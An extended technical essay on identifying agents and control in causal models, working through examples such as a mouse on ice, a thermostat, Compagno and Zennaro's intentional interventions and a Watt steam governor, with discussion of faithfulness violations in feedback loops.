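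The experimenter needs so much freedom because the proof relies on setting both probabilities to extreme values. To show that the mouse's choice is a decision, the experimenter first sets p = 1, so that the mouse always ends up on the side it chooses, and c = 1, so that the cheese is always on the right. Any mouse that maximises its chance of cheese goes right. The experimenter then moves the cheese to the left every time (c = 0), and the mouse has to go left. These settings work whatever p and c were at the start. If the mouse's choice has no effect on its position, all decision rules do equally well, and consistent tie-breaking keeps the mouse from switching rules in a way that would look like a response.

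Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the most restrictive. It rules out, for example, a robot that helps a person and shares the person's utility. For this case, Algorithm 1 still produces what they believe is the right mechanised graph, but Algorithm 2 assigns all the decisions to a single agent. They also describe an agent that can affect its own utility only by influencing another agent's decision rule. Algorithm 2 misses this agent and labels its decision and utility as chance variables.

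For experiments on animals and people, assumptions 2 and 5 look at least as demanding. No experimenter can make a mouse follow an arbitrary decision rule, and real mice don't respond to every small difference in their chances. Algorithm 2 can still find a decision under weaker conditions. The model must include the utility, or a variable on the way to it, that matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. The experimenter must be able to change mechanisms so that a different policy becomes best, and the policy must be able to respond. However, the algorithm may then also label variables as decisions when they are not.

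The theorem shows that, under all five assumptions, the algorithms recover the decisions and utilities in a system that already contains them. It does not independently support the claim that agency consists in adapting one's policy, which rests on examples such as the rock and the mouse.

### Interventions that agents know about

Changing the ice reveals the mouse's agency only if the mouse accounts for the change when it chooses a decision rule. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* distinguishes pre-policy (mechanism) interventions, which agents know about when they choose their policies, from post-policy (object-level) interventions, which they do not know about at that point.

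The paper's worked example is a job market. Half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy, but a firm's automated hiring system has data only on whether an applicant went to university. A job is worth 5 to a worker, while university costs a hard-working student 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard-working applicant, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from rejecting a hard-working one. In one equilibrium, everybody goes to university and the firm hires only graduates.

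Now suppose a lottery decides who goes to university, with even odds for everyone. A degree then carries no information about a worker. If the hiring system takes the lottery into account before it settles on a rule, it hires everyone, which is best for the firm. The average cost of university is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so a worker's expected payoff is 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, the system keeps hiring only graduates. Half of the workers then get jobs, and a worker's expected payoff is 2.5 − 0.75 = 1.75.

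The distinction depends on what the agent knows, not on when the intervention happens. Moving the cheese a week before the trial is a post-policy intervention if the mouse doesn't find out. Mishra and colleagues extend the scheme to cases where each agent knows about some interventions and not others. With two mice on the ice, for example, the experimenter could let only one learn that the cheese has moved.

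### Mechanisms as explicit parameters

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* represents mechanisms as parameters. Each object-level variable has a function with an adjustable parameter, and its mechanism variable takes the value of that parameter. For the mouse, the parameters could be p, c and the probability of choosing right. A separate set of equations determines the parameters, and one of these equations gives the mouse's probability of choosing right from p and c. The format suits AI systems, whose policies are often neural networks with numerical parameters.

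In this version, utilities are functions of the variables, not variables themselves. For example, one person might want as many bicycles in the world as possible and another as few as possible. If their utilities were variables in the graph, the two would always move in opposite directions as a matter of logic, without either causing the other. The paper therefore includes only the number of bicycles as a variable and defines both utilities as functions of it.

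A mechanism variable counts as an agent, relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality, if its response to every setting of the other mechanisms meets that standard. The paper's main standard is best response, or maximising expected utility given how everything else works. The mouse meets it if its decision rule maximises the chance of cheese for every p and c. At p = 0.5 every rule is a best response, so the definition requires no assumption about ties.

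Taken alone, the definition is very permissive. If the utility function is constant, every response is a best response, so even the clockwork toy is an agent. The paper calls such agents trivial. A non-trivial agent must also behave differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which excludes the toy. Read literally, this requirement doesn't exclude the ice that melts when the cheese machine runs hot, because the ice responds to another mechanism and any response is a best one under a constant utility function. Kenton and colleagues' second condition for terminal edges does exclude the ice.

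The paper's leading example of a single agent made up of several is the actor-critic method in reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward. A critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor uses these predictions to choose actions. Algorithms 1 and 2 identify both as agents. The actor's utility is the predicted reward, and the critic's is the accuracy of its prediction. Neither agent's utility is the reward itself, although the system as a whole seems to pursue it.

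Kenton and colleagues had suggested, without formal justification, that a simpler graph with one agent also describes this system accurately. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* proves that it does, in the sense that corresponding changes to the mechanisms produce corresponding results in the detailed model and the simpler one. In the simpler model, the agent's utility is the reward.

Another result limits when agency can emerge from parts. A variable in the simpler model cannot be a non-trivial agent if the mechanisms that make it up never respond to any others. The proof requires that every setting of the simpler model's mechanisms has a counterpart in the detailed model, and that the simpler model loses no information about the variable's direct causes.

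Whether a group behaves like one agent can also be a matter of degree. The paper simulates five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who vote on how much pollution to allow. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with a baseline that predicted no change, their error was 88.6 per cent lower when the median vote decided and 9.3 per cent higher when a randomly selected citizen decided.

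### Pushing the mouse

The test for the controlled variable gives a different result for the mouse. Suppose the mouse has chosen to go right and, as it slides, the experimenter shoves it into the left-hand square. This happens once, and the mouse doesn't expect it. The shove is a post-policy intervention that sets X to the left-hand square but doesn't change the mouse's decision rule.

The shove reduces the mouse's chance of ending up on the right from 0.75 to 0 and its chance of getting the cheese from 0.70 to 0.10. An experimenter would predict exactly these changes if nothing opposed the shove, so the test rules out control of both the position and the cheese outcome. The mouse cannot resist, because it has already made its only choice and no arrow leads from its position back to an action. Yet Algorithm 2 labels the same mouse an agent with the cheese as its utility.

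A defender of the test could object that ending the trial as soon as the mouse stops sliding is like gluing the knot to the table in the rubber-band experiment, because it gives the mouse no chance to act. The objection is sound for real mice, since a real mouse would probably turn round and run back. But the mouse in this model fails the test because the model contains no feedback loop.

A second move would close the feedback loop. Suppose that after its first slide, or after the shove, the mouse sees which end it has reached. It can then stay or run for the other end, which it reaches with probability 0.75. Otherwise, it slips and slides back. Since the cheese is usually on the right, the best rule for the second move is that the mouse stays if it is on the right and runs if it is on the left.

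| Second move | Chance of ending on the right, no shove | Chance of ending on the right, shove | Effect of the shove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Allowed | 0.94 | 0.75 | −0.19 |

The second move cancels three quarters of the shove's effect. In general, a fraction 1 − p of the effect remains, so a mouse on less slippery ice would cancel more. If the mouse couldn't see where it was, it would stop resisting the shove, as it should if it controls its position. A mouse that doesn't know about the shove and can't see its result does best by staying put, because it is more likely to be on the right than on the left.

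The mouse resists the shove without changing its decision rule, which already includes running when on the left. The shove therefore reveals part of the rule, but not whether the rule would change if the cheese moved. To test that, the experimenter has to lower c to 0.1 and let the mouse learn of the change. The mouse should then stay when on the left and run when on the right.

Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar two-decision problem in which a human can override an agent's choice. The agent observes its surroundings before each decision, so it can respond to the result of an earlier override. Algorithm 1 also finds an arrow from the mechanism of overriding to the agent's first decision rule, because an agent that knows how people override it will generally do better by planning for overrides. Unlike a known practice of overriding, which is a change of mechanism, a single unexpected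 override resembles the shove.

A clockwork mouse that always ran to the right when it was on the left would cancel as much of the shove as a live one. We could tell them apart by moving the cheese to the left, because only the live mouse would stop running to the right.

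## A thermostat: a controller that does not count as an agent

A thermostat, like the clockwork mouse that always runs back to the right, resists disturbances but keeps following the same rule even when the rule stops working. The rule is simple enough to write out in full, so we can calculate the result of each test.

Suppose a thermostat with its dial at 20 degrees sets a heater's output, h, by the rule

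h = 9(20 − T)

where T is the room's temperature. The output cannot fall below 0 or rise above 30. The room follows the equation

T = d + k·h

Here d is the temperature the unheated room would have, and k is how many degrees each unit of output warms the room. The figures are invented. Many real thermostats only switch a heater on and off, but one that adjusts the output gradually is easier to analyse.

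With k = 1 and d = 10, the room settles at 19 degrees and the heater's output at 9. The room stays one degree below the setting because the heater would be off at 20 degrees.

### Cold weather, a weak heater and a reversed heater

On a cold night, d drops from 10 to 0. If the heater stayed at 9, the room would cool by 10 degrees, to 9. The thermostat instead raises the output to 18, and the room cools by only one degree, to 18. The thermostat has cancelled nine tenths of the disturbance, and the remaining tenth matches the formula 1/(1 + kG) for a gain G of 9. Jamming the heater at 9 or wrapping the sensor in insulation would stop the thermostat from resisting the disturbance. The thermostat therefore passes the test for the controlled variable.

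The thermostat passes the test only when d is between about −13 and 20. Below that range, the heater is at its limit of 30, so any further drop in d lowers the room temperature by the same amount. Above it, the heater is off and the room warms with the weather. An experimenter who disturbed the room only in summer would conclude that nothing controlled its temperature.

Causal agent discovery changes k, the effect of the heater on the room. This counts as a change in the thermostat's environment if we draw the boundary as Marken does for organisms. He includes only the nervous system in the control system and treats the muscles as part of the environment, and the heater corresponds to a muscle.

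| Change | k | d | Output, h | Temperature, T | Temperature if h had stayed at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 19 |
| Colder weather | 1 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Heater half as effective | 0.5 | 10 | 16.36 | 18.18 | 14.5 |
| Heater reversed | −1 | 10 | 30 | −20 | 1 |

Halving k has much the same result as a cold night. The output rises from 9 to 16.36, and the room cools by 0.82 degrees instead of the 4.5 it would have cooled if the output had stayed at 9. Reversing the sign of k turns the heater into a cooler. The room is below 20 degrees, so the thermostat raises the output, which cools the room further and makes the thermostat raise the output again. This continues until the heater reaches its limit and the room is at −20 degrees, 21 degrees colder than if the output had stayed at 9.

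### A new output from an old rule

The output differs in each row of the table, but the rule stays the same. The output is always 9 times the gap between 20 and the final temperature, except with the reversed heater, where the output stops at its limit of 30.

An experimenter can check the rule directly by breaking the loop. If the thermostat's sensor sits in a water bath at 19 degrees, the output is 9 whether the heater is normal, weak or reversed. In a bath at 18 degrees, the output is 18. A thermostat that adapted to the weak heater, with k at 0.5, would have to double its gain to 18 to bring the room back to 19 degrees. Its output in the 19-degree bath would then be 18 instead of 9.

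In a mechanised causal graph, the two kinds of response are different arrows. To avoid a cycle, the modeller splits the temperature into T₀, which the thermostat senses, and T₁, which results from the heating:

T₀ → h → T₁

The arrow from T₀ to h means the value of the output depends on the temperature. If the thermostat adapted its rule, there would also be an arrow from the mechanism of T₁, which includes k, to the mechanism of h, which is the rule. Leave-one-out discovery finds no such arrow, because the rule is the same for every k. Algorithm 2 therefore finds no decision, utility or agent.

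Kenton and colleagues also conclude that a thermostat is not an agent. An existing thermostat would not adapt if its heater were changed to cool the room, so it does not meet their definition.

### The thermostat together with its designer

Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the reversal. For a machine that cools, a suitable rule is h = 9(T − 20), which would keep the room at 21 degrees when it would otherwise be at 30. The original thermostat would leave the cooler off and the room at 30. Because the design would have adapted, Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They do the same for AI systems whose policies are frozen after training.

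The claim fits their formal conditions if the model is coarse enough. Suppose the mechanism of h covers the whole process that gives the thermostat its rule, including the designers. The rule then responds to a change in k. It would stop responding if heaters had no effect on rooms, because the designers would have no reason to prefer one rule to another. If the temperature is the last variable in the model, the arrow is a terminal edge, and Algorithm 2 labels the heater's output a decision and the temperature a utility.

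The thermostat counts as part of an agent only if the modeller leaves out the step at which somebody chose its rule. In a model where the blueprint has its own variable, the designers change the blueprint when they learn about the reversed heater, but a finished thermostat still follows its blueprint in the same way. The blueprint then becomes the decision and the heater's output becomes a chance variable, as in Kenton and colleagues' thermometer example.

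Which variable counts as the utility also depends on what the model includes. Suppose the designers work for a company that cares about temperature only because comfortable customers buy more thermostats. If the model includes sales and the experimenter cuts the link between temperature and sales, the company stops adapting its designs to the effect of heaters on rooms. Sales is then the utility and temperature is a means to it, although the thermostat works as before.

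In a comment on the work of Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov objects that most readers think of agents as physical systems. A thermostat and its creation process can count as one object extended over time, but he suspects that most people would find this highly counterintuitive. The experiment is also impractical if the manufacturer has closed, because the experimenter can no longer tell it about a new heater and wait for the next model. The claim about an old thermostat then rests on what its designers would have done. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, replies in the discussion that he isn't very worried about practicality. He values such experiments mainly because somebody could run them in principle, which makes the concepts clearer.

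### Spinal reflexes and proper agents

Ryan Carey raised a related problem in the comments on the plain-language account by Kenton and colleagues. He accepts that the definition works once somebody has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. But to apply it to a physical system, we need to know what counts as a policy and whether anything that shapes the policy represents how the system's actions influence the world. He asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Carey doubts that such questions have objectively right answers, and he thinks the definition mostly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

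Everitt replies that evolution under other conditions would have given people another reflex. He therefore traces the reflex to "an agentic decision by evolution", just as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He gives the same answer for the ant. He also suggests a narrower class of "proper agents", whose agency is their own and not merely inherited from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably wouldn't quite. Everitt calls his thoughts on proper agents half-developed.

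The idea of inheritance explains why a thermostat's output rises when the room is cold and not when it is warm, because the designers knew that heaters heat. A history of selection can likewise explain why a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove instead of towards it. Two identical thermostats may therefore differ in inherited agency. A designer might have chosen the rule of one, while a worker who misread a drawing gave the other the same rule by accident. Only the first rule would have been different if the designer had known about a reversed heater.

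Yet both thermostats would hold the room at 18 degrees on the cold night, and we could calculate this from the two equations without knowing the thermostats' history. Inherited agency explains how a thermostat got its rule and places the purpose in its designers, but it adds nothing to the explanation of what the thermostat does with the rule. For reflexes, the purpose is even more remote, because natural selection favours whatever helps organisms to reproduce, and a reflex that protects a hand is only a means to that. Evolution also fits the assumptions of Theorem 1 poorly, because they require an agent to choose the best rule after every change, whereas natural selection can only work with the variants that happen to arise.

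Tracing a purpose back to its source can end at a proper agent, such as a person, because a person can adapt without being redesigned. Proper agents are also easier to test for than the broader class, because the experimenter only has to observe one physical system.

On Carey's question about how to divide up the variables, Everitt points to an appendix of the 2022 paper. The appendix describes a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses between options, such as several slot machines, and receives a reward after each choice. The program's policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first. If the modeller removes the first-round choice and reward from the graph and merges the mechanisms of the two rounds, the graph has an arrow from the reward's mechanism to the policy.

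The same steps make a thermostat appear to adapt. Each minute is a round with two variables, the heater's output and the temperature that follows. The output in the second minute depends on the temperature in the first. When the modeller removes the first minute, the mechanism of the output appears to respond to the mechanism of the temperature.

The second condition for a terminal edge prevents the mistake. Suppose all of the heater's warmth escapes through an open window, so that k = 0. An agent that heated the room to control its temperature would no longer have a reason to respond to the weather. But the thermostat still sets the output to 9 when the room is at 19 degrees and to 18 when the room is at 18. Its response doesn't depend on whether heating has any effect, so the edge is not terminal, and Algorithm 2 finds no agent. Carey's worry is still partly justified, because the repeated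 game alone did not distinguish a change of rule from a change of output.

A later essay by several of the same researchers, *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues), treats agency as a matter of degree. It discusses eight dimensions, including how many options a system has, how strongly it influences the world and how quickly it adapts, and places a thermostat below a fish and a fish below a human. It also proposes mechanism interventions at different timescales, since a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. Given the distinction between values and rules, the coat is a weak example of adaptation, because a person who always wears a coat in cold weather follows the same rule when the weather turns cold, just as the thermostat does.

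### Control as a fact about the present loop

*Perceptual Control Theory* (2011), an overview of the theory of that name, uses the thermostat as a familiar example of control. In the theory, whether control is present depends on what happens now when something disturbs the variable, so classifying a thermostat doesn't require a designer or an evolutionary history. The misread drawing makes no difference, because both thermostats cancel nine tenths of the cold.

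The same approach works for some reflexes. The Psychologist cites the iris, whose muscles control the intensity of light entering the eye. An experimenter can test this by brightening a lamp and measuring how much of the extra light the pupil keeps out. People also control light intensity by turning their heads, moving into the shade or putting on sunglasses. Because people can control the same variable in different ways, the article argues that we should identify behaviour by the variable under control rather than by a fixed path from stimulus to response.

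Control is a property of the whole loop, not of the thermostat alone. Reversing the heater, so that it cools the room when switched on, changes nothing inside the thermostat, but it turns negative feedback into positive feedback and ends control. The same thermostat therefore passes the test for the controlled variable in a house with a normal heater and fails it in a house with a reversed one. Under causal agent discovery, the thermostat is not an agent in either house, because its rule doesn't adapt.

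A defender of Perceptual Control Theory can reasonably say that a purpose may exist while a control loop works and disappear when it breaks. But Kenton and colleagues are interested in whether a system would find a new way to reach its goal after somebody changed its surroundings, because such a system is harder to stop than one that would fail. The test for the controlled variable was not designed to distinguish the two. A thermostat passes it, and so does a person who would notice the reversed heater and switch it off.

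### Where the dial belongs

If somebody turns the dial from 20 to 22 degrees, the thermostat follows the rule h = 9(22 − T), and the room settles at 20.8 degrees. A causal model can represent the dial in at least three ways.

| Where the model puts the dial | What turning the dial changes | Does the decision rule change? |
|---|---|---|
| In the decision rule | The rule itself | Yes, because somebody sets it directly |
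| Among the thermostat's inputs | A value, like the sensed temperature | No |
| In a utility | Which temperatures count as good | Yes, in response to the utility |

If the dial setting is treated as part of the thermostat's decision rule, then turning the dial is an intervention on the thermostat's mechanism. The rule changes because somebody changed it, so the change is not evidence that the thermostat adapts to anything.

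If we treat the dial setting r as an input along with the temperature T, the rule is h = 9(r − T). One rule then covers every position of the dial, so turning the dial changes only the value of r. This treatment is the closest to Perceptual Control Theory, where the reference is a signal that can vary over time, and Marken accordingly writes it as r(t).

The thermostat still does not count as an agent if we add a utility that depends on the dial, such as U = −(T − r)², which is highest when the temperature equals the setting. It can look like an agent because turning the dial changes the mechanism of U, and the thermostat's rule changes with it. But the edge from the mechanism of U to the thermostat's rule isn't terminal either. With the window open, the room at 19 degrees and k at 0, turning the dial from 20 to 22 still raises the output from 9 to 27, although the heater can no longer affect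 U.

A thermostat on its own is therefore not an agent, however the modeller represents the dial, but the person who turns the dial may be one. If the dial setting and the person's comfort are both variables, the thermostat and the heater are part of how the setting affects comfort. Suppose the person learns before a cold evening that the heater now cools the room. They can turn the dial down to 5, which keeps the heater off and the room at 10 degrees. Without that change, the thermostat's rule would have taken the room to −20. If the heater had no effect, the person would have no reason to touch the dial.

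MacDermott and colleagues use "retargetability" for a system's ability to adapt to changes in its utility. A thermostat looks very retargetable if the dial setting is modelled as part of its utility, since it follows any new setting at once, but if the setting is modelled as an input, turning the dial involves no adaptation. The thermostat's degree of agency on this dimension therefore depends on a modelling choice that no experiment on the thermostat can settle.

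Experiments can at least distinguish a new setting from a new gain. Suppose the output at 19 degrees jumps from 9 to 27. Either somebody has moved the dial to 22, or the gain has tripled to 27 with the dial still at 20. Measuring the output at a second temperature shows which change occurred. At 19.5 degrees, the output would be 22.5 with the new setting and 13.5 with the new gain. This method works for a thermostat because an experimenter can control the temperature it senses by putting its sensor in a water bath, but experimenters can rarely control what an animal or person senses so easily.

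### The room without anyone to heat it

Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, model the same kind of room differently, using three variables: the weather W, the heater H and the room's temperature T. The weather and the heater both affect the temperature but not each other. In their invented data, the heater is on whenever the weather is bad, and the room is always warm. The causal model cannot explain why the weather and the heater are correlated, so either the model is missing something or somebody is operating the heater to keep the room warm.

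They represent this second possibility with an intentional intervention, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent. The model contains two copies of the room with the same weather. Nobody intervenes in the first copy. In the second, which is the one we observe, the agent sets the heater according to the temperature in the first. This link explains why the observed heater depends on the weather. It also avoids a causal cycle, because the agent responds to the temperature the room would have had without its action, not the temperature its action produces.

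This is possible assuming the agent knows the causal structure of the room and acts before the weather changes. The agent doesn't have to be rational or choose the best action.

Compagno and Zennaro simulated 10,000 observations. Without an agent, a fair coin flip sets the weather (0 for bad, 1 for good) and another sets whether the heater is on. The temperature is the sum of the two, apart from negligible noise. The simulated agent turns the heater on if the temperature without the agent would be below 0.5, and off otherwise. According to a statistical test, the weather and the heater were independent without the agent and dependent with it.

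Working through the four equally likely cases reveals an oddity in this agent.

| Weather | Heater without the agent | Temperature without the agent | Heater with the agent | Temperature with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Off | 0 | On | 1 |
| Bad | On | 1 | Off | 0 |
| Good | Off | 1 | Off | 1 |
| Good | On | 2 | Off | 1 |

When the weather is bad and the heater would have been on anyway, the agent concludes that the room needs no heating and turns the heater off, so the room gets cold. The room is cold in a quarter of all cases, with or without the agent. The simulation therefore shows that the method can detect a dependence between weather and heater, but the agent it detects keeps the room warm no more reliably than a coin toss would. If the heater were always off without the agent, the agent would turn it on exactly when the weather was bad, and the room would always be warm,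 as in the invented data.

Compagno and Zennaro acknowledge that the method has limits. An agent that sets the heater exactly as it would have been anyway does not change the data. An agent that sets it at random does not create a dependence, although it may change how often the heater is on. Another limit is that the method would detect any working thermostat just as it detects a person, because the thermostat makes the heater depend on the weather. In this respect, the method is more like the test for the controlled variable than causal agent discovery.

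They also simulate an agent whose smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage. The agent smokes if the pleasure it would get without the intervention exceeds a threshold. Setting the damage to zero leaves the rate of smoking unchanged, but setting the pleasure to zero changes it, which identifies pleasure as the reason for smoking. Kenton and colleagues separate ends from means in a similar way, but they cut the causal links that lead from the effects, whereas here the experimenter fixes the effects themselves.

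Intentional interventions and the test for the controlled variable use different baselines. For the thermostat at the start of this section, the baseline for an intentional intervention is the temperature without the agent, which is that of the unheated room, d. The baseline for the test for the controlled variable is the temperature the room would have if the heater stayed at its present output. On the cold night, these temperatures are 0 and 9 degrees. Under both baselines, the cold should lower the temperature by 10 degrees, because a heater with fixed output adds the same 9 degrees before and after the cold arrives.

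The two baselines give different predictions when the heater becomes half as effective. The first is an unheated room, where the heater's effectiveness makes no difference, so it predicts no change. The second keeps the heater fixed at 9 and predicts a fall of 4.5 degrees. With the thermostat, the temperature falls by just 0.82 degrees. Only a comparison with the second baseline shows that the thermostat has compensated for most of the change.

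The baseline also affects what looks like a decision rule. While the heater is within its limits, the thermostat's settled output is 0.9(20 − d) when k is 1 and about 1.64(20 − d) when k is 0.5. Since d is the temperature without the agent, each expression could serve as the agent's function in an intentional intervention. A researcher who treated that function as the thermostat's decision rule would conclude that the thermostat had adapted to the weaker heater. This would be another behavioural illusion, because the thermostat follows h = 9(20 − T) throughout.

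## A steam engine governor: disturbing a variable versus fixing it

A thermostat has separate parts for sensing the temperature and producing the heat. The Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, uses one pair of swinging arms both to measure the speed and to adjust the steam supply. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, describes an engine that drives several looms. Connecting one more loom would slow the others unless the engine received more steam. The governor provides it in four steps:

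1. A vertical spindle turns at a rate proportional to the engine's speed, so it slows when the engine slows.
2. Two heavy balls hang from the spindle on hinged arms. As the spindle slows, the balls drop.
3. The falling arms move a sleeve, which opens the throttle valve.
4. More steam reaches the engine and stops it from slowing further.

If the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and the valve closes.

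The engine's speed, ω, changes according to

Iω′ = S − L

where ω′ is the rate at which the speed changes, S is the turning force (torque) from the steam, L is the opposing torque from the load, and I is the machine's inertia. The load is the disturbance. A cold night lowers the temperature of a room by a limited amount, but an extra load keeps slowing the engine until something offsets it.

Suppose that I is 4 and that the valve opening, o, follows the rule

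o = 10 + 2(100 − ω)

with the speed in revolutions per minute. Each unit of opening gives k units of torque, so S = k·o, and k is normally 1. (These figures are invented, and the rule is simpler than a real governor's.) With a load of 10, the engine runs at 100. If a new loom raises the load to 14 while the valve is stuck at 10, the engine loses one revolution per minute every second until it stalls. With the governor working, the speed settles at 98, where the valve opening is 14. The speed therefore passes the test for the controlled variable.

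### Why the speed still varies with the load

Textbooks often describe the governor as keeping the engine at a constant speed. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors*, was more careful in 1868, when he wrote that a governor keeps a machine's velocity "nearly uniform". Weinberger points out that the standard equations rule out a constant speed. Two conditions must hold once the engine and the arms have settled:

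n²ω² cos θ = g/l

S = L

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the spindle, n is the ratio of the spindle's speed to the engine's, g is gravity and l is the length of the arms. The first condition balances gravity against the outward pull of the rotation. The second requires the steam to match the load, since otherwise the speed would still be changing.

The valve links the two conditions. In the textbook model, the steam torque is S = α cos θ + c, where α and c are constants that depend on the design. Replacing S with L and solving for the speed gives

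ω² = gα / (n²l(L − c))

The settled speed is inversely proportional to the square root of L − c, so a heavier load always slows the engine. The valve's design affects the strength of this dependence more than the square root does, although Weinberger calls the dependence weak because of the square root. With c = 0, raising the load from 10 to 12 slows the engine by about 9 per cent. With a more sensitive valve (c = −90), the same increase slows it by only 1 per cent.

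No adjustment can remove the dependence completely. The governor can open the valve further only if the balls drop, and the balls stay lower only if the engine runs more slowly. Kang (2016), in *Origin of Stability Analysis*, lists this lasting offset among the drawbacks of early flyball governors.

### Two causal graphs for one engine

Weinberger represents the governor with a dynamic causal model, which includes rates of change as variables. Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon set out this type of model in 1994. At any moment, the speed affects the arms' angle, the angle affects the steam, and the steam and the load together affect the acceleration. The acceleration then changes the speed, which closes the feedback loop.

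Once the speed has settled, the acceleration is zero and the causal order is different:

load → steam → angle → speed

The load determines how much steam the engine needs, only one angle supplies that much steam, and only one speed holds the arms at that angle. The arrow between speed and angle has reversed and now runs from angle to speed. Weinberger argues that both graphs are correct, each at its own timescale. He compares the governor to a bathtub with the tap running. Widening the drain increases the outflow at first, but the water level then drops until the outflow matches the inflow again. In the long run, the size of the drain affects the water's depth but not the outflow.

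Weinberger concludes from the long-run graph that the governor's function is to match the steam to the load, which requires the speed to vary. He accepts that keeping the speed within a narrow range is also useful, but thinks the emphasis on constant speed has hidden how the governor matches steam to load.

Suppose that an experimenter couples a powerful electric motor to the engine and holds the speed at exactly 100. When the load rises to 14, the motor supplies the missing torque, so the balls stay where they are and the valve stays at 10. The governor no longer responds to the load. Because no arrow leaves the speed in the long-run graph, an experimenter relying on it might wrongly expect the steam to go on matching the load. Weinberger argues against equating control with intervention because a hard intervention on the speed keeps it perfectly constant by destroying the process that the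 experimenter wanted to study. He concludes that only the load, gravity and the length of the arms are suitable targets for anyone who wants the loop to keep working.

Holding the speed at several values in turn can still reveal the governor's rule, as the water bath did for the thermostat.

### A controller that accumulates past error

Some controllers do return the engine to exactly the same speed. They respond to the running total of past errors as well as to the present error. A controller of this kind for the same engine could follow the rule

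o = 2(100 − ω) + A/4

where A is the running total of 100 − ω, second by second. With a load of 10, the engine runs steadily at 100 when A is 40. If the load rises to 14, the speed dips to about 98.5 after four seconds and then recovers. By the time it is back at 100, A has grown to 56, which keeps the valve at 14 without any remaining error.

The principle behind controllers that can hold a quantity constant, such as a car's cruise control, is older than the 1920s, when Weinberger says they appeared. According to the Clerk Maxwell Foundation, Maxwell's 1868 paper distinguished "moderators", which respond in proportion to the error, from true governors, which also respond to its running total. Watt's device is a moderator by that standard.

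The two controllers also differ in whether they have a setpoint, or target speed. The first rule, o = 10 + 2(100 − ω), is equivalent to o = 2(105 − ω), so nothing in the governor's behaviour makes 100 its target rather than 105, although the mill's owner may prefer 100. With the accumulating controller, A stops changing only at a speed of 100, whatever the load. Weinberger therefore says that controllers with accumulation have a setpoint in a sense that Watt's governor does not, and that they must somehow keep track of it internally.

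Fixing the speed also affects the two controllers differently. If the motor holds the engine at 98, Watt's governor keeps the valve at 14. The accumulating controller adds 2 to its total every second, so it keeps opening the valve until the valve is fully open. An experimenter would find no fixed relation between speed and valve opening for this controller, because the opening also depends on how long the error has lasted.

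### Three interventions on the same engine

Adding a disturbance, fixing a variable and changing a mechanism have different effects on Watt's governor. In the simplified model, the experimenter can change the mechanism by halving the boiler pressure, so each unit of valve opening produces half as much torque (k = 0.5).

| What the experimenter does | Load | Speed | Valve opening | Steam torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
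| Nothing | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Adds a loom | 14 | 98 | 14 | 14 |
| Adds a loom and holds the speed at 100 | 14 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Halves the boiler pressure | 10 | 95 | 20 | 10 |

Adding a loom to the engine's load tests whether the governor resists a disturbance. Holding the speed fixed breaks the feedback loop, which removes the resistance. Halving the steam pressure leaves the loop intact but changes the feedback function, and the governor still operates by its old rule, like the thermostat with a weak heater.

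An attempt to fix a variable may only disturb it. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, observes that setting a controlled variable requires overpowering the control system. An intervention strong enough to do so pushes the system into an unusual state, where its behaviour may reveal little about normal operation. A weaker one only adds another influence, which Kennaway compares to attaching a prosthesis instead of performing surgery. For example, a small motor that adds 4 units of torque to the engine raises the speed by only 2, because the governor cuts the steam by 2.

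Someone who doesn't know about the control system can easily misread the result. In Kennaway's example, a candle near a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the warm thermostat turns down the furnace. An observer might look for a way that the furnace detects candles.

### Causes without correlations

An experimenter might hope to avoid these difficulties by recording the running machine and inferring the causes from correlations. Methods that do this commonly assume faithfulness, which means that causally connected variables are also statistically dependent, except where the structure of the causal graph itself implies independence. This assumption can fail. Weinberger (2023) notes in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* that exercise burns calories but may lead a person to eat more, and the two effects could cancel out. The usual defence of faithfulness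 is that an exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence.

Kennaway replies that control systems violate faithfulness routinely, because their function is to cancel the effects of disturbances. He demonstrates this with simulations. In the simplest one, the controller accumulates error:

o′ = 100(r − q)

q = o + d

Kennaway set the reference value r to zero and let the disturbance d vary smoothly and randomly on a timescale of about a second. The loop settled in about a hundredth of a second. He simulated 1,000 seconds.

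| Variables | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and output | No | −0.999 |

He treats any correlation below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero, because slowly varying signals provide few independent measurements. The variables with direct causal links therefore appear unrelated, while the two with no direct link are almost perfectly correlated. Powers found a similar pattern in people who tracked a cursor.

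A short calculation explains why both correlations are zero. Since r is zero, the first equation makes q proportional to o′, the rate of change of the output. For any quantity x, the integral of x·x′ over a period is half the difference between the final and initial values of x². If x ends where it started, the integral is zero, and so is the correlation between x and x′. The output therefore has no correlation with q, even though q alone drives it. The output is also nearly the mirror image of the disturbance, so q is nearly proportional to the disturbance's rate of change, and the same calculation applies. Neither result depends on a special choice of gain.

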